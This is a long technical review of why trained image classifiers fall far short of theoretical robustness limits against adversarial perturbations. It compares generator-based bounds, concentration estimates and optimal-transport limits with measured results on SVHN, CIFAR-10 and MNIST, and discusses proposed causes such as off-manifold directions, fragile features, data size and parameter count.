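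The corresponding factor for the checkerboard described earlier is about 110, so the trained networks are much closer to the ideal than to that example. Some of the remaining shortfall is unavoidable, because the correction of about a fifth for ten equal classes would reduce ResNet-101's latent factor from 2.4 to about 2.

The conversion factor may reflect the theorem more than the networks, because the modulus measures the generator's largest stretch and a network's nearest boundary often lies in another direction. The estimation procedure also increases the factor if it uses a latent distance longer than 0.158. If the best choice was 0.3, for example, that distance alone would contribute a factor of 1.9.

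Even the best possible classifier might therefore have a conversion factor well above 1. The networks could still account for part of that factor, since another classifier might be able to place its boundaries where crossing them changes the image a lot.

The off-distribution factor is the clearest evidence of a weakness in the networks. Relabelling every input by its nearest generated image, as in the second theorem, keeps this factor at 2 or below, so any higher value is avoidable in principle. If the measured in-distribution value is accurate, relabelling would reduce the Wide ResNet's gap from 500 to at most 34. It would do little for ResNet-101, whose factor is only 2.2.

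On SVHN, the off-distribution factor falls from 8.5 to 2.2 as the networks become more complex. Fawzi and colleagues point out that this fits their theorem, because the modified classifier is usually more complex than the original. But the CIFAR-10 results do not fit this pattern. The two ordinarily trained networks have factors of 21 and 30, although both are much more complex than LeNet.

If DeepFool overestimates all three kinds of robustness by the same proportion, the latent factor is too low and the other two are correct. If it performs worse in pixel space than in latent space, the off-distribution factor is too low. In both cases, the total gap is larger than the table shows.

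### Whether nonlinearity explains the gap

When they mention the gap, Liao and colleagues describe the networks as "highly-nonlinear" and note that a classifier reaches the upper bound when its boundaries are flat in latent space. They expect quantum classifiers to fall short of their own bound too. A quantum classifier is usually linear, but the generator and the encoding of images into quantum states are not, so the boundaries in latent space will usually be curved.

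The measurements suggest that curved boundaries in latent space explain only a small part of the classical gap. Of the three factors, only the latent factor directly measures the amount of boundary in latent space, and it is between 2.4 and 6.4. Dividing it out of the Wide ResNet's total still leaves a gap of 94. If DeepFool had overestimated latent-space robustness threefold, the latent factors would rise to between 7 and 19, but the total gaps would rise as well.

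The gap does not grow consistently with network depth. On SVHN, the latent factor is 2.6 for LeNet and ResNet-18 and 2.4 for ResNet-101. On CIFAR-10, it is lower for the Wide ResNet than for the shallower VGG network. For unconstrained robustness, the deeper SVHN networks were closer to the limit than LeNet, with gaps of 33 and 26 compared with 92.

This last comparison is uncertain because DeepFool seems to be more accurate on a LeNet than on a ResNet. If it overestimated the robustness of both ResNets by a factor of 2.9, as it did for the Wide ResNet in the 2023 tests, and was exact for LeNet, ResNet-18's unconstrained robustness would be 0.0038 and ResNet-101's 0.0048, close to LeNet's 0.0039. The deeper networks might therefore not be more robust than LeNet, but the results still provide no evidence that they are less robust.

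Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured how sharply a Wide ResNet's response to an image curves in pixel space, relative to its slope. The average was 74 for an ordinarily trained network and 4.3 and 1.7 for two adversarially trained ones. Strong curvature is thus associated with fragility, and it could contribute to the off-distribution factor. Since adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, the comparison does not show that curvature causes the fragility.

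Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to classify perturbed images correctly than to classify ordinary ones. They argue that a boundary that stays away from all the training images can be much more complicated than one that only separates them by class. This is compatible with the theorem, which favours flat boundaries only in latent space.

### The adversarially trained network

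The adversarially trained Wide ResNet is ten times as robust as the ordinary one in the unconstrained measurement. Most of the improvement comes from the off-distribution factor, which falls from 30 to 4.2, while the latent and conversion factors each fall by only about a sixth. Adversarial training thus mainly protected the network against perturbed images that the generator cannot produce, and did much less to bring the boundaries in latent space closer to the ideal.

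Mądry and colleagues trained the network against perturbations that change each colour value by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255. This limits the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, whereas the table reports robustness in the l2 norm. If all 3,072 values change by 8 steps, the perturbation has an l2 length of 1.74. A perturbation that changes only one value exceeds the limit once its l2 length is more than 0.031. The training therefore included some perturbations that are long in the l2 norm but left out much shorter ones.

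Training a network with l2 perturbations makes it more robust to them. Rony and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of l2 length up to 0.5. A network from Mądry and colleagues classified 56.1% of images correctly, while one that Rony and colleagues had trained with their own l2 attack classified 67.6% correctly. Adversarial training could therefore probably have achieved a gap smaller than 50 in 2018.

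Fawzi and colleagues nevertheless had good reason to choose this network. They cite *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, in which Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-tested several defences with stronger attacks. Two defences that had appeared to achieve 75% accuracy fell to 10% or less. An adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy against a standard gradient attack, and on only 0.2% of images did that attack fail and a gradient-free attack succeed. However, Uesato and colleagues used the l-infinity norm, so their results do not establish how robust the network is in the l2 norm.

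The reported error rates on unperturbed images also differ, for unexplained reasons. Mądry and colleagues report 12.7% for their network (87.3% accuracy), while Fawzi and colleagues report 16.0% for the model they took from Mądry and colleagues.

### Generated images and real photographs

The image-space limits depend on one trained generator per data set and on samples of 100 latent vectors. Fawzi and colleagues give no margin of error for the limits of 0.36 and 0.10 and no results for other types of generator. A smoother generator would have produced a lower limit and, for the same measured robustness, a smaller gap.

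One conference reviewer of Fawzi and colleagues' paper also questioned whether generated images are a suitable test, because a smooth generator inevitably produces images between two classes. For example, blending the latent vectors of two people's faces gives a plausible face that could belong to either person. A tiny change can flip the label of such an image, but this would not explain why networks fail on clear photographs. The reviewer still considered the paper a significant contribution.

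The example needs a small correction, because the average of two random latent vectors has a length of only about 7, while nearly all random ones have a length of about 10. The generator would almost never receive such an average as input. Gradually rotating one vector into the other keeps the length near 10, and if the generator is smooth, the images along the way must still pass from one class to the other.

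The comparison between the limit and the measurements is still fair despite this objection, because both concern the same generated images. But the measured values may not apply to photographs, and later measurements support that doubt. DeepFool found a median of 0.26 for an ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs. If we use the length of the mid-grey image in place of the average length, this corresponds to a normalised robustness of about 0.009, almost 50 times the 0.00020 in the table. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported averages of 0.023 and 0.030 for two other networks on CIFAR-10 photographs in the original DeepFool experiments.

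The adversarially trained network shows a similar difference. It classified more than half of the photographs correctly under perturbations of length 0.5, so its median normalised robustness against those attacks was above 0.018. The value for generated images was 0.0020.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because medians and averages are usually higher than the 25th percentile and the ordinary networks were trained separately. But a difference of almost 50 times is too large to confidently attribute to the choice of percentile, and it suggests that many of the generated images were unusually close to a decision boundary.

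Dividing the limit of 0.10 by the Wide ResNet's median on photographs gives a ratio of about 11 with DeepFool and about 31 with the strongest of the later attacks. These ratios don't properly measure the gap for photographs, because the limit applies to the 25th percentile of generated images, but they show that the factor of 500 depends heavily on which images the networks classified.

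## Other estimates of the limit, and whether the bound is too high

The gap could mean that trained networks are less robust than they could be, or that the bound is higher than any classifier can reach. Several groups have since estimated limits in other ways. Most of them bound robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size, whereas Fawzi and colleagues bound the size of the perturbation needed to change the label.

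### Separate classes need a steep generator

The image-space limit assumes a smooth generator. Latent vectors from a single normal distribution form a connected set, and a continuous function maps a connected set to another connected set. If photographs of cats and ships form separate clusters with almost nothing in between, the generator's output has to change from one cluster to the other within a very small latent step.

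*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to calculate how steep this crossing must be. For two equally large, bell-shaped clusters with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, the generator's Lipschitz constant must be at least

σ · exp(D²/8σ²).

With σ = 1, this is 7.4 for D = 4 and about 268,000 for D = 10. If the probability between the clusters is zero, no finite constant is large enough.

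A one-dimensional example shows how much this loosens the bound. The generator maps a single latent number, in increasing order, onto the two clusters with centres 10 apart. With two equal classes, a latent distance of 0.319 is enough to change the label of a quarter of the inputs. Multiplying this distance by the Lipschitz constant gives a limit of about 86,000, which is too large to be useful. The modulus of continuity gives a much tighter limit of 7.7, because it measures the generator's largest change over a step of 0.319 rather than its steepest slope.

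The natural classifier puts its boundary halfway between the clusters, and its robustness at the 25th percentile is 4.3. The limit is 1.8 times as high, because the modulus measures a step across the whole gap, while an attacker only has to push an input to the middle. Steep stretches loosen the bound, but in this example by much less than the factors of 11 to 500 in the image-space measurements. Part of the rise in the limit is also real, since well-separated classes are easier to classify robustly.

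Trained generators are often not steep enough. The same paper reports tests of two common types, GANs (the family that includes DCGAN) and variational autoencoders, on pairs of one-dimensional clusters. Once the clusters were far apart, both types had Lipschitz constants far below the required minimum. The autoencoders produced many samples in the gap between clusters, while the GANs failed to reproduce parts of the data.

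If a DCGAN has the same fault, its distribution is smoother than that of real photographs, and the robustness limit derived from it is too low for them. Some of its images would also be blends of two classes, which might explain why networks were so much less robust on generated images than on photographs. But nobody has established whether natural photographs form separate clusters. GANs produce convincing celebrity faces, which suggests that photographs of this kind, at least, do not.

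Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps, reproduced the separate clusters in these tests. Their networks had fairly small Lipschitz constants, but the model applies the network repeatedly, so the stretching from each step multiplies. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues could still apply if the modulus is that of the entire chain of steps. The latent vector would then include the noise from every step, or about 3 million numbers for a small colour image and 1,000 steps.

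### The difference between generated images and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues also prove a limit for real data that the generator only approximates. They measure the quality of the approximation by the 1-Wasserstein distance δ, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the generated images to give them the same distribution as the real ones. If the modulus ω is concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly, then

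average unconstrained robustness ≤ ω(the sum over all classes of [φ(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Φ(−aᵢ)]) + δ.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(aᵢ) is again the probability of all classes other than i. The sum is an upper bound on the average latent distance to another class. For ten equally probable classes, the bound is 0.473.

The proof pairs every photograph with a generated image, so that the average distance within pairs is δ. If the classifier gives the two images different labels, moving the photograph to its partner changes the label. If the labels agree, an attacker can move to the partner and then continue to the nearest image with another label. In both cases, the length of the path is at most the distance to the partner plus the partner's robustness.

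Fawzi and colleagues did not estimate δ, which could be as large as the rest of the bound. If every colour value in a small photograph differed from its generated counterpart by 13 brightness steps, δ would be about a tenth of the image's length, about equal to the CIFAR-10 limit at the 25th percentile. A generator with 100 latent numbers could easily fail to reproduce that much fine detail. The limits for photographs may therefore be considerably higher than 0.10 and 0.36.

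### Searching the data for errors that are hard to reach

Researchers can also estimate the limit directly from photographs, without a generator. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, introduced intrinsic robustness, the highest fraction of inputs that any classifier in a stated family could classify correctly under perturbations of a given size. Their family contains every classifier that misclassifies at least a fraction α of unperturbed inputs. It excludes perfect classifiers because they have no errors for an attacker to reach.

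An attacker with perturbations of size ε succeeds on every input within ε of an error. The best classifier in the family therefore has its errors where as few other inputs as possible are nearby:

intrinsic robustness = 1 − the smallest possible probability of an error region after enlarging it by ε,

where the region must have a probability of at least α before the enlargement. For photographs the best region is unknown, so Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for one.

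For l2 perturbations, the researchers' algorithm builds the region from balls centred on training images. It adds one ball at a time, choosing the ball that takes in the fewest additional images when enlarged. The researchers then measure the finished region on separate test images. They prove that the result approaches the true value as the numbers of balls and images grow together, provided the algorithm finds the best balls, which it may not do in practice.

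On CIFAR-10 with α = 5%, the search found a region that held 5.14% of the test images and grew to 5.83% under perturbations of length 0.49. Apart from sampling error, the limit on robust accuracy is therefore at least about 94.2% at that length, and at least 93.4% at length 0.98. The network that Rony and colleagues trained reached 67.6% at length 0.5. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a region that held 1.08% of the images grew to 2.12% at length 1.5. The most robust l2 classifier in the comparison, by Schott and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 80%.

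These numbers imply that no valid theorem about this family can set a limit on robust accuracy much below 94% at this perturbation size. They are not upper limits, because a better region might exist, and finding it would raise the estimate. The corresponding classifier is wrong inside the region and right everywhere else, so building it requires knowing the correct answer for every possible input. The result does not show that any training method could find such a classifier.

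Ordinary errors also explain part of the gap, because robust networks usually misclassify more than 5% of unperturbed images. Mahloujifar and colleagues corrected for this in a test with l-infinity perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps. They set α to 12.7%, the error rate of the network from Mądry and colleagues. The region they found grew to 29%, while attacks on the trained network succeeded on 53% of images.

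### Half-spaces give higher estimates

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, showed that the search with simple shapes could be very inaccurate. They tested it on 784-dimensional normal data, for which they could calculate the exact answer. With α = 5% and an l-infinity perturbation of 1, the best region grows to 25.95%. The older method, which used boxes for this norm, found a region that grew to 89.75%, while their new method, which uses half-spaces, found one that grew to 26.37%.

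They chose half-spaces after extending the isoperimetric inequality to normal distributions that vary more in some directions than in others. For l2 perturbations, the best half-space lies at the far end of the direction with the greatest variation. Suppose images vary most in overall brightness, with a standard deviation of 7 in l2 distance. A classifier that errs only on the darkest 5% of images is then vulnerable to perturbations of length 0.5 on Φ(−1.645 + 0.5/7), or 5.8%, of images.

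Real images are not normally distributed, so the algorithm tries many directions. It finds the main directions of variation in the data, moves each half-space until it holds a share α of the images, and keeps the one that grows least.

The published comparison on image data uses CIFAR-10 and the l-infinity norm, with changes of up to 8 steps. The best region found by the newer method grew from 5.2% to 6.3%, while the older method's region grew to 18.1%. The newer result raises the minimum estimate of intrinsic robustness from about 82% to 93.7%.

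The MNIST result changes the earlier interpretation more. Mahloujifar and colleagues had found a region that grew to 8.3% under l-infinity perturbations of 0.3. Attacks succeeded on 10.7% of images for a trained network, so that network seemed close to the limit. A search using half-spaces found a region with a similar error rate that grew to only 1.75%, so the network had seemed close to the limit because the earlier search was poor.

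Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of fragility on these data sets. Their results support this well for the perturbation sizes they tested. Their estimates of the limit are close to 1 − α, the accuracy without an attack, so concentration forces hardly any additional errors.

### One generator for each class

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also models images with a generator, but uses a separate one for each class. Fawzi and colleagues had pointed out that such a conditional generator is not smooth as a whole, because different classes use different functions. Each function only has to cover the variation within one class, so none has to cross a gap between classes.

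The main theorem limits robust accuracy. Let pᵢ be the probability of class i, and let L be the largest of the generators' local Lipschitz constants. These constants must hold around all but a share δ of the latent vectors (δ here is not the Wasserstein distance). If a classifier errs on at least a share α of the images in every class, then

robust accuracy ≤ 1 + δ − the sum over all classes of pᵢ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L).

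The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality to the errors within each class. If α is 5% and ε equals L, then Φ(−1.645 + 1) is 0.26, so robust accuracy cannot exceed about 74% (plus δ). Zhang and colleagues round this to 75%.

They state this example for every classifier with an overall error rate of at least 5%, but the formula requires 5% errors in every class. A classifier may instead concentrate its errors in one class, where they are harder to reach, and the theorem includes a weaker limit for that case:

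robust accuracy ≤ 1 + δ − the smallest value, over all classes, of pᵢ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(α/pᵢ) + ε/L).

With ten equal classes and the same α and ε, this gives about 92%. The published numerical limits also match the formula that requires errors in every class.

For the experiments, Zhang and colleagues generated handwritten digits and small colour images of ten ImageNet classes similar to those in CIFAR-10. They trained networks on the generated images with several robust training methods, attacked them, and compared the most robust results with the theorem:

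| Generated data | l2 perturbation | Limit on robust accuracy | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (α = 1.5%) | 1.0 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Digits | 2.0 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Digits | 3.0 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet classes (α = 15%) | 1.0 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet classes | 2.0 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet classes | 3.0 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The limit hardly falls as the perturbation grows, but the networks' accuracy falls steeply. For digits, the gap is small at a perturbation length of 1 and very large at 3.

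The limits depend on L, which Zhang and colleagues estimated by trying 2,000 random neighbours of each latent vector and recording the largest stretch. Random directions rarely match the steepest one, so this method underestimates L, as they acknowledge. For example, if a generator stretched one of 100 directions tenfold and left the others unchanged, the method would give about 5 instead of 10. A larger L would raise the limits only slightly, because they are already close to 1 − α.

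To check whether the theorem's limit was too high, they also measured in-distribution robustness, which allows only perturbed images that the generator for the same class can produce. For any classifier, imagine a second one that gives the same answers on generated images and the correct answer everywhere else. Its robust accuracy equals the first classifier's in-distribution robust accuracy, so the true limit for its family must be at least that high.

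In-distribution robust accuracy was much higher than unconstrained robust accuracy and came close to the theorem's limit, especially for the ImageNet classes. This is the most direct evidence that the accuracy limit is not much too high. However, searching for perturbed images within the generator's output is difficult, and the result depends on the starting point and is sensitive to one of the search settings. Every perturbation the search misses makes in-distribution robustness look higher than it is.

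The researchers also estimated a Lipschitz constant of 27 for an ordinary GAN trained on all the digits together, compared with 8 to 10 for most single digits. They report that with this constant, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gives no useful limit for perturbations shorter than 3. This is true of the simpler forms of the theorem, but the general formula for ten equal classes still guarantees that a perturbation of length 3 changes the label of about 18% of images.

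### Ambiguous images

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the searches for error regions permit unrealistic errors because they ignore what the images show. With two bell-shaped clusters, one per class, the error region that grows least lies at the outer edge of one cluster, on the side farthest from the other class. Any sensible classifier would get those inputs right and make its mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

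They therefore require the errors to fall on images that people find ambiguous. CIFAR-10H, a data set of human judgements, records how often people chose each label for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − the share of people who chose the official label + the largest share for any other label.

If 60% of people see a cat, 30% see a dog and the official label is "cat", the uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. It ranges from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different one. The average is below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that the leading robust networks misclassified. Zhang and Evans therefore searched for the region that grows least among regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

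With α = 5%, the l2 estimates on separate test images were:

| l2 perturbation | Without label uncertainty | With label uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% | 1.8 points |
| 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% | 4.5 points |
| 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% | 9.0 points |

The last estimate varied by about 2.5 points between repeated runs. A better search could raise all of these values, so they aren't strict caps. They also apply only to classifiers whose errors are ambiguous enough, and future classifiers may make different kinds of errors from current ones.

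For l-infinity changes of up to 8 steps and an error rate of about 8%, accounting for label uncertainty lowered the estimated limit from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. By these figures, ambiguous images account for about a third of the 24-point gap between the original estimate and that network.

Another experiment suggests that removing such images would not help much. Zhang and Evans let a robust network decline to answer on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty, and its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Even if the network had failed on every removed image, its accuracy would have risen only to 60.7%. Most of its failures were on images that people label fairly consistently.

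### Images that an attacker can make identical

Limits derived from error regions don't constrain a classifier that makes no errors on unperturbed data. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive a limit that covers this case too. If two images from different classes are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. The classifier gives that point a single label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two.

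The researchers counted the unavoidable errors by taking 2,000 training images from each of two classes and finding the largest set of such pairs in which no image appears twice. Any classifier makes at least one error on each pair, so 400 pairs would limit robust accuracy on the 4,000 images to at most 90%. For two classes, this limit is exact, because some classifier achieves it on those images.

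They applied the method to two classes from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Adversarially trained networks fell short of the l2 limit on all three datasets. Training no longer converged beyond perturbation lengths of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet an attacker needed a much larger perturbation on CIFAR-10 than on the other two to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

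This method probably overestimates the limit for the full distribution, because classifying 4,000 known images is easier than classifying every image of the two classes, and a larger sample would contain more close pairs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport and derives general formulas for the lowest error any classifier can have under attack.

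Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, extend the approach to many classes, where counting pairs is not enough. Suppose three equally likely images come from different classes. If an attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is correct half the time. If the attacker can move all three to the same point, no classifier can be correct more than a third of the time.

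Dai and colleagues record every group of images that an attacker can make identical. They then find the highest average probability of a correct answer, given that the probabilities within each group add up to at most 1. Because the number of groups grows very quickly, they also calculate limits from small groups only, and these were close to the exact value at commonly used perturbation sizes. Adversarially trained networks fell much further short of the optimum with many classes than they had in earlier two-class comparisons.

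### Data that occupy very little of the space

High-dimensional data do not necessarily make classifiers fragile, though the theorems about concentration of measure can give that impression. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated, meaning that most of its probability lies in a very small part of the input space. This property is different from concentration of measure.

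The geometric reason is that an input is robust only if it lies deep inside the region with its label, and in many dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. Shrinking the radius of a ball by a tenth in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰ of its volume, and the inputs of a robustly classified class must fit into what remains.

Natural images plausibly meet this condition, since nearly all random combinations of pixels look like noise. But the condition does not guarantee robustness, because two classes can each occupy a tiny volume and still be close enough that a small perturbation moves an image from one to the other.

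### Limits on distance and limits on accuracy

Every numerical comparison leaves a gap, usually a large one, between the limit and the robustness of trained networks. Fawzi and colleagues bound the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Their main theorem bounds a percentile of that distance, and their version for real data bounds its average. The error-region searches, the class-by-class generators and the conflict methods concern accuracy at a fixed perturbation size.

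| Estimate | Quantity | Data and perturbation | Estimated limit | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | Distance, 25th percentile | Generated CIFAR-10 images | 0.10 of average length | 0.0002 to 0.0020 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Accuracy | CIFAR-10, l2 of 0.49 | At least 94.2% | 67.6% (at 0.5) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy | Generated ImageNet classes, l2 of 2.0 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
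| Prescott and colleagues | Accuracy | CIFAR-10, l-infinity of 8/255 | At least 93.7% | 66% |
| Zhang and Evans | Accuracy | CIFAR-10, l-infinity of 8/255, ambiguous errors | About 82% | 66% |

Converting a gap in accuracy into a gap in distance requires the full robustness curve. Raising every image's robustness from 0.49 to 0.51, a 4% increase, could raise a network's robust accuracy at 0.5 from zero to 100%. The difference between 67.6% and 94.2% could therefore correspond to either a small or a large factor in distance.

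The CIFAR-10 limit of Fawzi and colleagues implies one point on such a curve. For perturbations a tenth of an image's length, about 2.8 for the mid-grey image, no classifier's answer can stay unchanged on more than 75% of the generated images. If the generator stretched all distances equally, the same limit would allow about 95% for perturbations of length 0.5. This is close to the 94.2% that Mahloujifar and colleagues found, although they count errors rather than changed answers.

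The l2 searches on CIFAR-10 photographs only cover perturbations up to a length of 1.5, so they do not test whether a classifier could approach the distance limit of 2.8. They make it unlikely that the true limit on accuracy for small perturbations is much lower than the bound, but the 50- to 500-fold gaps in unconstrained distance could still partly reflect a loose bound.

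## Why trained networks fall short, and how far robust training has helped

The estimated limits on accuracy lie well above what networks achieved in 2018, so at least part of the shortfall comes from the networks and how people train them. Researchers have proposed several causes, which are compatible and bear on different parts of the measured gap.

### Directions that leave the data distribution

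Photographs of one kind of object seem to occupy a thin, curved surface (a manifold) in the space of all pixel values. Ordinary training checks a network's answers only on this surface, so the answers could be anything for inputs just off it, and an attacker can choose those inputs.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) tested this idea on data whose surface was known exactly. The researchers took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. For each adversarial image, they searched for the nearest image that these transformations could produce from the same letter and font. The nearest was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image off the surface at nearly a right angle. A rougher version of the test on handwritten characters gave the same result.

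The right angle shows that attacks move images little along the surface, but not that the attacks specifically avoid it. The letter images have 784 pixels and the transformations have only six degrees of freedom, so even a random direction would typically make an angle of about 85 degrees with the surface.

In a second experiment, Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, the networks made fewer errors on new data, and attacks confined to the surface succeeded less often. But unconfined attacks succeeded about as often as before, except on adversarially trained networks.

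This cause fits the off-distribution factor in the 2018 measurements. Adversarial training reduced that factor sharply, as one would expect if it trains a network on the space around the surface. But this cause can't explain why networks also fell short by factors of 11 to 21 when every perturbed image had to come from the generator.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of image space a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and changed it until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real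 photographs of one class. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, some part of it is probably close to any photograph of a dog.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy under l-infinity perturbations had lower-dimensional regions, down to about 250 dimensions for the most robust. This is a correlation, and adversarial training could produce both properties. The simple geometric model in the same paper also leaves much unexplained. Raising a region's dimension from very low to the maximum in that model reduces the typical distance from a random point to the region from about 22 to about 7, which is still far more than the perturbations of about 0.1 that make ordinary networks fail.

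### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that much of the fragility comes from patterns that really predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation of a permitted size. Training for accuracy rewards every useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

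Suppose a classifier has two measurements of each image. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each alone gives 97.7% accuracy. The most accurate way to combine them is to add 4 times the first to 40 times the second, which gives 99.8%. But a typical input is then only 0.2 from the decision boundary, four fifths closer than the 1.0 it would be with the first measurement alone.

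To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing.

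In a stricter version, all images of one class received the same wrong label. Anything a person could recognise in the training images now pointed to the wrong answer, yet the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

Fragile features could contribute to two of the three factors in the 2018 gap. If the generator reproduces these features, a network that relies on them can classify two generated images differently even though they differ only slightly, which would raise the conversion factor. If an attacker adds the faint pattern of a dog to a picture of a cat, the generator may be unable to produce the altered image, and the effect would appear in the off-distribution factor. The 2018 data don't show how much fragile features contribute to each factor.

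The main objection is that some perturbations involve no such features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 network and tested the perturbed images on four others, trained identically except for their random starting weights. A perturbation that also affects those networks has probably altered a feature of the data, while one that barely affects them has exploited a quirk of the attacked network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug.

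When the attack could change each colour value by at most one brightness step out of 255, 64% of the successful perturbations affected the other networks less than a tenth as much as swapping in a photograph of the new class would. At eight steps, only 0.2% did. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with perturbations designed not to affect other networks. The new networks reached 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

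Bugs therefore matter most for the smallest perturbations, which are what Fawzi and colleagues tried to measure. In the 2026 tests, changing an ordinary network's shared features enough to flip its answer took an average l2 perturbation of 0.38. The strongest attacks on the ordinary Wide ResNet described earlier had median lengths of 0.09 to 0.13. The networks and types of average differ, but the comparison suggests that bugs shorten the distance by a factor of about three or four.

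The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its error low when its weights shift slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at one brightness step from 64% to 28% but did not change the 0.38 figure, which adversarial training raised to 1.61.

Researchers also disagree about whether removing fragile features is enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that keeps mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network classified 42.2% of images correctly under changes of three steps but only 2.0% under changes of eight, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training at eight. By their account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took a similar drop as evidence that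 robust features alone don't make a robust network. Crawford and colleagues' own explanation is that the fragile features come back, because the robust features are partly built out of fragile ones and ordinary training doesn't force a network to use the fragile ones only in combination.

### More data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that, in a simple statistical model, training a robust classifier can take far more examples than training an accurate one. This holds for any training algorithm and any type of classifier.

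A simplified calculation shows how a classifier can be accurate without being robust. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A linear classifier uses the average of its training images as its weights, after flipping the signs of those from the second class. With one training image, it classifies about 98% of new images correctly, and a typical image is about 11 from the decision boundary. With 25 training images, that distance rises to 39, and the maximum possible is 55. Adding training images barely improves accuracy, which is already near its limit, but it keeps improving robustness because averaging reduces the noise in the weights, which gives an attacker extra directions to exploit.

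The amount of extra data needed for real images is less clear. Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training on their letters. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) concludes that the amount depends on the data distribution. The letter experiment also showed that more images don't make an ordinarily trained network much more robust. A lack of data therefore explains the limits of adversarially trained networks better than it explains the much larger gaps in ordinary ones.

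### More parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network may need to be very large to fit its training data smoothly. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples of d values each, so closely that it also reproduces random noise in the labels. Leaving out constants, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least

√(nd/p).

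CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. By the usual rule of thumb, 50,000 parameters are enough to fit 50,000 labels, but the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of at least 55 for a network of that size. With 38 million parameters, about the size of a common Wide ResNet, the minimum is 2. It falls to 1 only at 154 million parameters, so a smooth fit takes d times as many parameters as fitting the labels alone.

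If the omitted constants are close to 1, this could account for a factor of about two in the robustness of a Wide ResNet and a much larger factor in small networks. But the law only gives a minimum, so a network with enough parameters can still be steep, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent it.

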